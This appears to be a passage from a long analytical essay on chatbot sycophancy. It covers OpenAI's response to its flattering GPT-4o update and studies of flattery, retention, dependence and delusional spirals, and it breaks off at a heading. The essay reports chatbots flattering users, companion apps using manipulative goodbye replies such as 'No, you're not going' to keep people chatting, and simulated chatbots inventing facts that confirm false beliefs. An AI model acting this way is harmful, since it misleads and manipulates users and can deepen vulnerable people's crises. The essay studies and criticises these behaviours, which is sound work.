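OpenAI promised many changes in its two posts. Its release notes show that it made some of them, but the notes are a poor source of evidence about others.

| Promise | Evidence in OpenAI's release notes |
|---|---|
| Treat behaviour problems such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to stop a launch, even when A/B tests look good | None, but a launch that OpenAI stopped would leave no entry |
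| Add sycophancy tests to the launch checks | None, but OpenAI publishes safety tests for its major models separately |
| Sometimes let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch | No entry under that name |
| Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | Announcements of small changes, but limitations for only some of them |
| Let users choose between several default personalities | Settings for style and tone, warmth and emoji use |
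| Seek broader public input on default behaviour | Changes to the Model Spec in September 2025, based partly on public input |
| Give long-term user satisfaction more weight | None |

The communication promise is the easiest to check. In January 2026, OpenAI announced a change to the system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant's personality, a small adjustment that it might once have made quietly. It published limitations alongside a voice update and the o3-pro model in June 2025, but these concerned audio quality and missing features. Its notes on four updates to its everyday Instant models between February and May 2026 mention changes to tone or style but list no limitations, so users could not learn from them whether a new model flattered people more than the old one.

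OpenAI also withdrew a version of its o4-mini model in June 2025, less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected more content flags. This is evidence of better monitoring after launch, but OpenAI's most important promise was to stop bad updates before launch. In March 2026, it updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…", which encourage users to keep the conversation going. The launch checks had either missed these phrases or let them through.

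### A measurement failure or a preference for growth?

On a charitable reading, OpenAI made a mistake any company in its position could have made. The tests it ran gave good results but missed the flattery. The training problem was not unique to OpenAI, since Anthropic's preference model also rewarded agreeing with users. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports that experts thought there was no easy fix for chatbots that are too eager to please. Testers' hunches can also be wrong, and if staff complain that every new model feels off, a company that always listens to them will never release anything. OpenAI has not said how often its testers had objected to earlier updates, or how often they had turned out to be right.

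But a sycophancy test might not have prevented the launch. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Steven Adler criticised OpenAI, his former employer, for not having such tests, and then asked what they would have shown. OpenAI might only have tracked the results, as it did with its deception tests. It would also naturally have compared HH with GG, which already flattered people, so HH might have looked only a little worse.

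The less charitable reading is that OpenAI's decision-making favoured growth. The company had counted return visits for two years before it had a launch test for sycophancy. It had reasons to build one sooner. A researcher had described the risk of sycophantic models in 2021. In March 2025, Altman received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and he asked colleagues to look into them. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

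OpenAI had also released an earlier model because users liked it. When it introduced a GPT-4o update in August 2024, it said that users tended to prefer the new model, but admitted that it couldn't say exactly how the answers differed. OpenAI was being candid about a hard research problem, but it still released the change without fully understanding it.

OpenAI's own remedy is some evidence for this second reading, because it went beyond adding the missing test. The company also promised to block launches based on human judgment even when A/B results were good, a rule that would have stopped the April launch. The return to GG is harder to interpret. Measurement failure can't explain it, because Altman had already said publicly that GG was too sycophantic. But the reported reason for the return was the model's skill at maths, science and coding, so it isn't clear evidence of a preference for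 growth.

I would put most weight on OpenAI's admission that it let users' measured approval outweigh a concern it had no way to measure.

That is a less serious charge than chasing growth. Even the four unnamed employees, who said HH's users came back more often, did not say OpenAI chose HH for that reason.

Records of other launches could distinguish the two readings, especially launches where users rated one version's answers higher but came back more often to another, perhaps because the first finished their tasks sooner. A company that was only bad at measuring what helps people would tend to release the version with the better ratings, while a company that put growth first would release the one with more return visits. It would also help to know what OpenAI did, once it had a sycophancy test, with candidates that failed it but had good usage figures. The written reasons for choosing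 HH in April would show whether anyone cited the return rate.

Some of these records may eventually become public. The subpoena from the 42 state attorneys general demands documents on user engagement and retention, internal policies and model sycophancy, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* reports that at least eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging among other things that it had weakened safeguards to put revenue first. OpenAI says that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them.

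## Does flattery bring users back?

A company has a commercial reason to flatter its users only if flattery keeps them coming back. The flattering GPT-4o update reportedly kept users coming back in OpenAI's test, but the company withdrew it too soon for anyone to learn whether the effect would last. Outside researchers can't run tests on ChatGPT's users, so they have asked people whether they would use a flattering chatbot again and measured how long a manipulative one keeps people talking.

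### What people say after one conversation

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in Science on 26 March, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common flattery is. They tested 11 models, four from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven that anyone can download, from developers such as Meta and DeepSeek. Earlier tests had mostly checked whether a model agreed with a false fact, but this one checked whether it approved of what the user had done or planned to do. A chatbot can contradict users and still approve of their actions, for example by telling someone who thinks they did something wrong, "You did what's right for you."

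Among answers that clearly approved or disapproved, the researchers counted the share that approved. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, the models approved of the user's action 48% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and members vote on who was in the wrong. In every post they chose, members had voted that the writer was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. On 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models approved 47% of the time.

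Overall, the models in the paper approved 49% more often than humans did. That figure depends on which humans the models are compared with, and the forum's name may attract harsh judges. But the forum result held up when the researchers used other baselines, including the judgments of paid crowd-workers.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel from the forum, then read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or took the forum's view. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds.

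People who received endorsement became more certain that they were in the right, by 43% and 62% in the imagined quarrels and 25% in the live chats. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 21% and 28% in the imagined quarrels and 10% in the live chats. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received endorsement.

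The participants also rated the flattering chatbot's answers 9% to 15% higher in quality, and trusted its competence and integrity 6% to 9% more. They said they were 13% more likely to return to it with similar questions. In the live chats, this was a rise of about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. A warm, human-like style did not make people more likely to return than a neutral, machine-like one, so a company can't expect to remove the appeal of flattery just by making its chatbot sound colder.

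The 13% figure compares a chatbot that took the user's side with one that told them they were wrong. Some of the gap may come from disliking criticism rather than liking flattery. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot, because people often read neutral replies as approval. The figure also measures what people intended to do, and people who have just enjoyed a conversation may overestimate how often they will want another.

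### Three weeks with a flattering chatbot

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used three chatbots, all running on GPT-4o, in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They instructed the first to support the user's views and the second, the challenging version, to point out flaws in the user's reasoning. For the third, the neutral version, they had a model remove any remaining validation from each answer before the user saw it.

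In one study, 500 people had a short conversation about a personal problem with each of three chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, without knowing which was which. When asked which one they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than anyone else to say that it gave the most useful advice. The other 45% preferred the neutral or the challenging chatbot, so if a company flattered everyone, nearly half its users would not get their first choice.

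In the main three-week trial, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of the three chatbots or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it, mostly about something unwise they had done or were tempted to do, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. Users of the flattering version felt more understood than the neutral group, and the feeling grew over the three weeks, although the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations.

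After three weeks, users of the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to their close friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale. These users were also slightly less satisfied with their social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent as much time with other people. The effects are small, and three weeks is too short to show whether they would grow, but they suggest that a flattering chatbot could replace some of the conversations people now have with their friends.

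The trial is much less informative about retention. The researchers scheduled the conversations and paid people to take part, with a $10 bonus for completing all 12. Nearly 16% of the people with a chatbot dropped out, and the rate did not differ significantly between versions. If flattery strongly increased retention, fewer people should have dropped out of the flattering group, but the payments could easily have hidden a moderate effect.

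*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports an even longer experiment, in which researchers randomly assigned people to chatbots they had adjusted to be relationship-seeking or relationship-avoiding and tracked the users' preferences over 20 daily sessions. A preference that lasts for 20 sessions is better evidence than one measured after a single chat, but it doesn't show that users would open the app unprompted.

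### How companion apps answer a goodbye

A company can also increase use by making a conversation harder to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), a Harvard Business School working paper, examined how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations on each of six apps. After four exchanges, the simulated user said it was leaving, and two of the researchers judged whether the app's reply was manipulative.

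They classed 37.4% of the replies from five of the apps as manipulative. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, produced none. Including it would lower the overall share to 31%.

About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Friends say the same when saying goodbye, so "manipulative" may be too strong a word for some of these replies, but it fits the 13% in which the companion used the language of physical restraint. The study did not establish whether the companies wrote these tactics into their instructions or the models learned them in training.

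The researchers then tested the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The companion replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages taken from the apps, and they could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 people read a short goodbye exchange from a fictional app. They rated, on 100-point scales, how likely they would be to stop using the app or criticise it to others, and how far they thought its maker was legally liable and deserved to be sued.

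| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Would stop using it | Would criticise it | Company is liable | Company deserves to be sued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 46 | 35 | 58 | 17 |
| Curiosity hook ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") | 3.60 | 43 | 36 | 64 | 17 |
| Physical restraint ("No, you're not going") | 1.59 | 74 | 67 | 76 | 37 |
| Pressure to answer ("I didn't even get an answer!") | 1.46 | 60 | 52 | 61 | 20 |
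| Leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?") | 0.98 | 48 | 39 | 66 | 16 |
| Neediness ("Please don't leave, I need you!") | 0.93 | 70 | 62 | 76 | 31 |

All five manipulative replies kept people talking for longer. The number of messages rose by as much as 14-fold, a ratio that is large partly because hardly anyone kept writing after a neutral farewell. In absolute terms, the curiosity hook kept people for an extra 82 seconds on average.

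Curiosity explained people's response to the hook, and anger explained some of the extra messages after each of the manipulative replies. People did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued and found that about three quarters of the participants had repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were just being polite. A count of messages sent would record these replies as engagement. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hook worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, and people expected to enjoy continuing no more after the hook than after a neutral farewell.

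Restraint and neediness made people significantly more likely to say that they would leave the app, speak badly of it and hold the company liable. Pressure to answer made them more likely to say that they would leave and speak badly of the app, but had no significant effect on perceived liability. "You're leaving already?" raised only perceived liability. The curiosity hook, which gained the most messages, had no significant effect on any of these measures. A company that feared a backlash would therefore have a reason to drop restraint and neediness, but might well keep the hook.

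The hook may put users off more than it did in the ratings experiment, though. The researchers compared it there with a curt farewell, "Okay. That's all for now", instead of their friendly neutral one, and a warmer comparison might have made the hook look worse. Participants also read the hook only once, whereas a real user might see it every night and come to resent it. De Freitas (2026), summarising the project in an April webinar of the same title, added that people who suspected manipulation responded less to the curiosity hook.

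The experiments also involved only a single chat with a companion that participants didn't already know. Guilt had no effect on how long they stayed, but it might affect someone who has talked to the same companion for a year. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) cites an earlier study by De Freitas in which about half of Replika's users had romantic relationships with their companions.

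Real conversations also run longer when they turn romantic. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed the logs of people, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Conversations also went on for longer after the chatbot ascribed grand significance to something or misrepresented its own sentience. These are correlations, and someone in love would probably have written more anyway.

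### Users who notice, and users who are grateful

Flattery could also drive users away once they recognise it. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments from the second half of 2025 on Reddit's ChatGPT forum. Some users had detected the flattery by pitching the chatbot a business idea they knew was bad. Others had put the same question to a rival chatbot, or asked it twice with opposite slants.

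Many users stayed and worked around the flattery. About 8% of the discussion concerned custom instructions for making ChatGPT more critical, and some people had learned to skip the compliments. Others left, including one who switched to xAI's Grok and was pleased when it called an offensive joke rude. Another user had believed in a project because ChatGPT praised it, but gave it up after learning that the praise meant little. Losses like these might not show up in a short A/B test, because it can take users months to discover that a chatbot praises everything.

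About 9.5% of the Reddit discussion expressed serious concern about sycophancy, and 10% expressed positive feelings about it. These estimates are rough because the researchers made them by counting words from lists. People who post about ChatGPT on Reddit are also not typical customers.

The favourable comments are the best evidence for the opposing view, that users return because validation helps them. Some users said it had helped them recognise abuse or get through a mental health crisis. A mental health practitioner praised GPT-4o for telling people that it had taken courage to seek help. Another user compared its manner to "unconditional positive regard", the acceptance that the psychotherapist Carl Rogers thought essential to therapy. Someone with nobody to call late at night may have a good reason to open the app every night.

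The three-week trial partly supports this view. Users of the flattering chatbot found their conversations more helpful than the neutral group did, and felt better after them. But Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that the benefit carried over into the rest of users' lives. Users did not feel better understood by other people, and their emotional wellbeing was neither better nor worse than the neutral group's. An average across 1,364 people could miss a large benefit to a few people in crisis, or a serious harm.

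Accepting a person does not require endorsing everything they do. The flattering replies in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were less likely to consider the other person's side of the quarrel, but a kind reply could still do so. A company could preserve the benefit these users describe by making its chatbot kind without having it agree automatically.

### Whether people stay for months

Longer conversations may not lead to longer subscriptions, and the difference can be worth a lot of money. If a subscription costs $20 a month and 90% of subscribers renew each month, the average subscriber stays for ten months and pays $200. If flattery makes people send more messages but lowers the renewal rate to 88%, the average subscriber pays about $167. If it raises the rate to 92%, they pay $250. A two-week test could detect the extra messages in either case but end before the first renewal. De Freitas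 and colleagues note that many companion apps have session lengths that rival those of games, yet lose a large share of their users in the long run.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) comes closest to measuring who stays. It followed people who used social chatbots and checked later whether they still did. The odds of still being a user nearly doubled with each step up the study's scale of how intensively people interacted at the start. Neither using the chatbot for companionship nor confiding in it clearly predicted staying. This counts against the theory that attachment keeps customers, although people who began by seeking companionship did interact more intensively later, which could have kept them indirectly. The study also linked sustained companionship to lower wellbeing. Because it didn't assign people to use a chatbot more or less, it can't show why the heavy users stayed.

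The published evidence is fairly good on what people say they will do and on what they do in the minutes after they say goodbye to a chatbot, but poor on whether flattery keeps them for months. None of these researchers randomly gave people a flattering or a candid chatbot and then let them come and go for half a year without paying them. A chatbot company could easily do this by keeping a small random group of its users on a more candid version and comparing renewals, much as Facebook has run long experiments on its own users. If the candid group renewed just as often, the company could stop flattering people without losing subscription revenue.

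## Why do average metrics miss harm to a few users?

A company could compare renewals to learn whether flattery pays, but it would learn almost nothing about the few users who came to serious harm. Renewal rates, return rates and satisfaction scores are averages, and one badly harmed user in a thousand hardly changes an average. If 98 teenagers chat for 10 minutes a day and two chat for 200, the average is under 14 minutes. OpenAI's figures show a similar pattern. Teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, but up to 2% of them chat for over three hours straight, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026).

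### Who fared worst in the OpenAI and MIT research

OpenAI had evidence about its heaviest users before it released the flattering GPT-4o update. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 4,076 people who used ChatGPT's voice mode, 1,743 of them very heavily. The heavy users were slightly more likely than the others to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority of either group did. Heavy users were also slightly more upset by changes to its voice or personality. The survey reached only people who chose to answer a pop-up, so it may have missed those with the strongest feelings in either direction.

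Phang and colleagues used software to label signs of emotion, such as seeking support, in the chats of about 6,000 heavy users. Most of these users rarely or never triggered a given label. The top tenth triggered it regularly, and a few did so in more than half of their conversations. They warned that effects on such a small group "may not be noticeable when averaging or sampling across the whole platform".

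*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the month-long trial mentioned earlier, which was part of the same project. The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and paid them $100 for finishing. Of the 2,539 people they recruited, 981 finished. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a format (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with a subject for the daily chat (personal, practical or up to the user). Everyone answered questionnaires about loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use of it.

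The conditions the researchers randomised had mixed effects. People with the engaging voice used the chatbot for 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for people who typed. For the same amount of use, people with either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than those who typed. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but less dependent.

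The clearest pattern involved how long people chose to chat, which the researchers had not randomised. Those who spent more time each day ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people, and reported more dependence and compulsive use. This is only a correlation, and Phang and colleagues found that people who were already short of company had a weak tendency to chat more. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but could not adjust for events during the month. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have chatted more and felt lonelier because of the breakup.

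The pattern was also modest, with a correlation of −0.217 between time spent and the change in people's social contact. Time spent therefore accounts for less than 5% of the variation. Even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, far less than people who talk to a chatbot all night. Because no group went without a chatbot, the trial can't show whether four weeks of ChatGPT was better or worse than none. To find out whether long use does harm, researchers would have to randomise time spent, for example by capping half the participants at ten minutes a day.

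### How many people show signs of a crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users might be in serious trouble. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that, among people active in a given week, around 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some people fall into more than one group. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% was about 560,000 people, a calculation that Landymore, in *OpenAI Data Finds Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users Might Be Suffering*, credits to Wired. The same calculation for attachment gives 1.2 million.

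OpenAI's staff wrote detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like, asked outside clinicians to check the definitions, and used the guides to measure real traffic. Their main difficulty was that the cases are rare. A detector that catches most of them will also wrongly flag many healthy people, even with a tiny error rate, because there are so many healthy people.

Suppose the detector flags 70 people in 100,000. It might have caught 40 of 50 real cases and raised 30 false alarms, or caught 60 of 120 real cases and raised 10 false alarms. OpenAI's post doesn't give the detector's error rates, so readers can't tell which is closer to the truth. The company said its estimates might change materially. They also cover a single week, and more people would show signs at some point over a year. A chat log also can't establish a diagnosis, because a novelist or a worried relative may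 write much the same things as a patient.

OpenAI does not appear to have updated these estimates. Its *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than one billion, which would mean 700,000 people at the old psychosis and mania rate. But the mix of topics in the test conversations it introduces doesn't reflect how often those topics come up in ChatGPT, as Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* points out.

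The closest thing to a second measurement is a study of Claude, in which researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto used software to search almost 1.5 million conversations for signs that the chatbot might be distorting a user's beliefs or actions. They found severe potential to distort the user's sense of reality in about one conversation in 1,300, according to Futurism's *New Study Examines How Often AI Psychosis Actually Happens*. This rate is not comparable to OpenAI's similar figure, which counts people rather than conversations. The researchers measured potential for harm and did not confirm that anyone was harmed.

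### What a test on 100,000 people can detect

Suppose a company gives its old model to 100,000 people and a new one to another 100,000. At OpenAI's rate, about 70 people with the old model would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If the new model doubled the rate, about 140 people with the new model would. Chance alone typically produces a gap of about 12 between two groups with 70 cases each, so a company that counted these signs would have little doubt that something had changed. The increase would still be clear if 30 of the original 70 were false alarms and only the 40 real cases doubled, because the company would see 110 people flagged instead of 70.

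Now suppose the company only asks users to rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5. The average is 4, and ratings typically differ from it by about a point. If the 70 extra people are all distressed enough to drop from 4 to 1, the average falls by 70 × 3 / 100,000, or 0.0021.

| What the company measures | Old model | New model | Typical gap from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 70 | 140 | 12 |
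| Average satisfaction, if the extra 70 all rate it 1 | 4.0000 | 3.9979 | 0.0045 |
| Average satisfaction, if the extra 70 all rate it 5 | 4.0000 | 4.0007 | 0.0045 |

The company could detect a fall of 0.0021 by testing about 3.6 million people on each model, and ChatGPT has more than enough users for that. But a product team would have no reason to worry about such a tiny fall, since slightly slower replies might also cause it. Satisfaction may not fall at all, because someone whose chatbot agrees that he has made a historic discovery may be delighted with it. In that case a larger test would only make the company more certain that users preferred the harmful model. Retention would mislead the company in the same way, because a person with a growing delusion may open the app every day.

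Futurism reports that, in the Claude research, users who gave their conversations a thumbs up or down rated the potentially distorting ones more favourably. If the pattern holds for other chatbots, approval ratings will mislead anyone looking for this kind of harm.

A company that measures the harm directly still needs a large enough test. With 10,000 people on each model, it would expect 7 cases on one and 14 on the other, a gap that chance could explain. The test also has to last long enough, since a delusion may take weeks to develop.

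Averages can also hide the value of a safeguard. OpenAI tested what it calls safety summaries, part of an effort to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the summaries. OpenAI could therefore add the feature without losing user approval, but a company that chose features by user preference would have had no reason to build it.

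Safety tests can instead look for the harm directly. In October 2025, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies such as psychosis to the standard safety tests for future models. Outsiders can run such tests too. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of leading models. It found that newer models responded much better to obvious crises but sometimes struggled with role-play and creative writing about suicide. These tests measure only the chatbot's replies, not what happens to real people afterwards, but the results don't depend on whether the user was pleased.

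### How a rational person could spiral

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to test whether sensible users protect themselves, as a company might hope, especially once they know that chatbots flatter. The simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, meaning that she changes her beliefs by exactly as much as the evidence warrants, given what she assumes about its source.

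In the model, vaccines are safe, but the user starts out undecided about whether they are. In each round she voices an opinion, and the more strongly she believes something, the more likely she is to voice it. The chatbot then draws two facts at random, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth, and tells her about one. An impartial chatbot picks either fact and reports it accurately. A flattering one says whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to make something up. The researchers varied how often the chatbot flattered and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting. They classed a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user became at least 99% sure that vaccines are unsafe.

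Each fact multiplies the user's odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, in favor of the claim it supports. If she starts from even odds, she needs 12 more facts for the falsehood than against it to become 99% sure that it's true. With an impartial chatbot, that happens by chance less than 1% of the time. But suppose she says that vaccines seem dangerous, and a flattering chatbot agrees. Her belief in the danger rises from 50% to 60%, which makes her more likely to say it again. If she does and the chatbot agrees again, her belief rises to 69%, and after another such exchange, to 77%.

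When the chatbot always flattered, half of the simulated users became nearly certain of the falsehood. Even when only one reply in ten was flattering, clearly more users did so than with an impartial chatbot. A chatbot that made things up at random, regardless of the user's opinion, made fewer users nearly certain at every setting, so the agreement did damage beyond that of the false claims.

Making the chatbot stick to the truth reduced the number of spirals but did not eliminate them, because it could still choose which facts to present. When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, an impartial chatbot gives her a fact that supports this 40% of the time. A flattering but truthful chatbot with two facts to choose from can do so whenever at least one of them supports her belief, which is 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). As long as she keeps voicing the false belief, most of what she hears will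 support it.

Chandra and colleagues then warned the user that the chatbot might be flattering her, and she estimated how often from its replies. The warning helped a great deal, but a chatbot that flattered her in 10% to 50% of its replies still caused more spirals than an impartial one. She didn't know which replies were flattery, and ignoring them all would have thrown away real evidence, so she discounted them, sometimes by too little. Heavier flattery was less dangerous because she noticed it and stopped trusting the chatbot. A chatbot that flattered her using only true facts was more dangerous to the warned user than one that made things up, probably because selective facts are harder to detect.

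The researchers call their ideal user an upper bound on how well real people could resist. I doubt that, because the model leaves out some protections that real people have. The chatbot is her only source of information, so she can't ask a doctor or a sister. She never gets bored and closes the app. She also starts out giving the falsehood a 50% chance of being true, which is plausible for an unfamiliar medical question but not for a belief such as being trapped in a false universe. If she had started at one in 1,000, she would need 29 more facts for the falsehood than against it to become convinced, and she would hardly ever voice it. Chandra and colleagues say that a more sceptical starting point lowers the rate of spirals without changing the overall pattern. The model therefore shows that flattery can mislead a careful reasoner, but not how often it misleads real people.

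### Do chatbots harm vulnerable people or attract them?

The model is compatible with both sides of the main dispute. In the model, flattery causes the spirals but does the most damage to users who are already half convinced.

There is good evidence that people in difficulty seek chatbots out. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) followed 18 Americans who used general chatbots for emotional support. Many turned to them because therapy was too expensive, the waiting list was months long, or they didn't want to burden their friends. If such people have more crises than other users, their distress may be why they chat. But most started with tasks such as emails or homework and drifted into personal matters, and some described growing dependence and one-sided validation. A study of 18 people who already used chatbots this way can't show how common either path is.

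In *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026), the psychiatrist Marlynn Wei says that people who talk to a chatbot about everything else naturally end up talking to it about their troubles. On this account, a chatbot doesn't need to attract vulnerable people in particular, because it already has a billion users and some of them will become vulnerable. Mills Rodrigo adds that anecdotes suggest people without existing conditions can also develop delusions. Chandra and colleagues recount one such case, an accountant with no history of mental illness who cut ties with his family on a chatbot's advice. But nobody has a history of psychosis before their first episode, so cases like his can't rule out a hidden vulnerability.

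The companies tend to emphasize users' own circumstances. OpenAI wrote that emotional distress exists in every society, so a growing user base will include people who experience it. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems team, told Wired that OpenAI's changes might direct more people in crisis to professional help. Anthropic's researchers found that potentially distorting conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not say why, but suggested that users might be growing more comfortable discussing vulnerable topics.

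The most serious cases don't settle the question either. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites a Wall Street Journal report that linked long ChatGPT conversations in 2025 to at least seven suicides, but notes that such links don't prove the chatbot was the cause. Journalists and lawyers find these cases because a chatbot was involved, so the cases don't show how many similar deaths would have happened without one.

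I think both explanations are probably true, though the evidence for harm is strongest for small effects. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people randomly assigned to a flattering chatbot became surer that they were in the right in a quarrel. Prior vulnerability can't explain that difference, but the effect is much less severe than psychosis.

A company could learn more from the test on 100,000 people described above. Random assignment would put about the same number of vulnerable people in each group, so a difference in the number of crises could be attributed to the model. OpenAI has reported a narrower result, estimating that its October 2025 update cut unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. It did not say whether fewer users went on to show signs of psychosis or mania.

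## What did OpenAI do when users disliked a less flattering model?

Safety changes to a chatbot affect all its users, most of whom were never at risk. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated people less and pushed back against delusional thinking, and some users complained that it was cold. Over the following year, OpenAI had to decide several times how much of GPT-4o's manner to restore.

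By then the company knew much more about the risk than it had in April. In June, Heidecke, its head of safety systems, had given staff a presentation on making ChatGPT safe for vulnerable people. The harm was also becoming public. By November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries had found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

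### GPT-4o returns for paying users

When OpenAI announced GPT-5, it said it would shut down GPT-4o. Users protested, and within days Altman said paying customers could keep the old model. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes his Reddit post: "ok, we hear you all on 4o." He also said OpenAI would look at how many people used GPT-4o when deciding when to retire it.

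OpenAI restored GPT-4o, the more validating model, because some paying customers wanted it back. It later explained that it had listened to "a subset of Plus and Pro users" who asked for more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model and who preferred GPT-4o's warmth (OpenAI, 2026).

It is less clear whether OpenAI feared losing subscribers. Offering GPT-4o only to paying users fits that explanation, but running a second model for hundreds of millions of free users would also have been expensive. Free users, who make up most of ChatGPT's audience, stayed on the safer model.

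The protesters had a reasonable case. A writer or a lonely person who has spent months with one model loses something when it disappears overnight. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some users could grieve for GPT-4o as they would for a friend. She thought that socially ostracised or neurodivergent people might benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot.

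These are good reasons for a gradual transition, but GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for another six months, while OpenAI received more evidence against keeping it. In August, the parents of Adam Raine sued the company. Raine, a California teenager, had talked to ChatGPT about suicide before taking his life in April. After the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. In October, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on technology, and psychiatrists at Stanford found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. GPT-5 still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

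### A slight fall in time spent

That autumn, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, reportedly told investors on a private call that people were spending slightly less time on ChatGPT. She linked the fall to content restrictions that took effect in early August, according to TBPN Digest's *OpenAI CFO acknowledges ChatGPT growth slowdown tied to content restrictions* (2025), a summary of a technology podcast. The report originally came from Alex Heath's newsletter, Sources, which relied on someone who was on the call. The public evidence is therefore third-hand, though her exact words could matter a great deal.

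The digest's title refers to a slowdown in growth, but Friar reportedly admitted only that time spent had declined. She had initially disputed data from outside research firms, which had found that ChatGPT's growth had stalled. ChatGPT had gone from 250 million weekly users in September 2024 to more than 800 million, and a product can gain users while each of them spends less time on it.

The cause is also hard to establish because the restrictions arrived in the same month as GPT-5. People might have left conversations sooner because ChatGPT refused more requests, because it was colder, or because the new model solved their problems faster. A comparison of time spent before and after August can't separate these explanations. OpenAI could have separated them with an A/B test that kept the restrictions the same and varied the model.

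OpenAI had said that less time in the product was often a good sign, so by its own standard a slight fall was not necessarily bad news. Investors evidently cared about it anyway. According to the digest, OpenAI's plan to loosen restrictions for adults from December suggests that the company thought the restrictions reduced engagement. This is plausible, but Friar is not reported to have given it as the reason.

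### Code Orange

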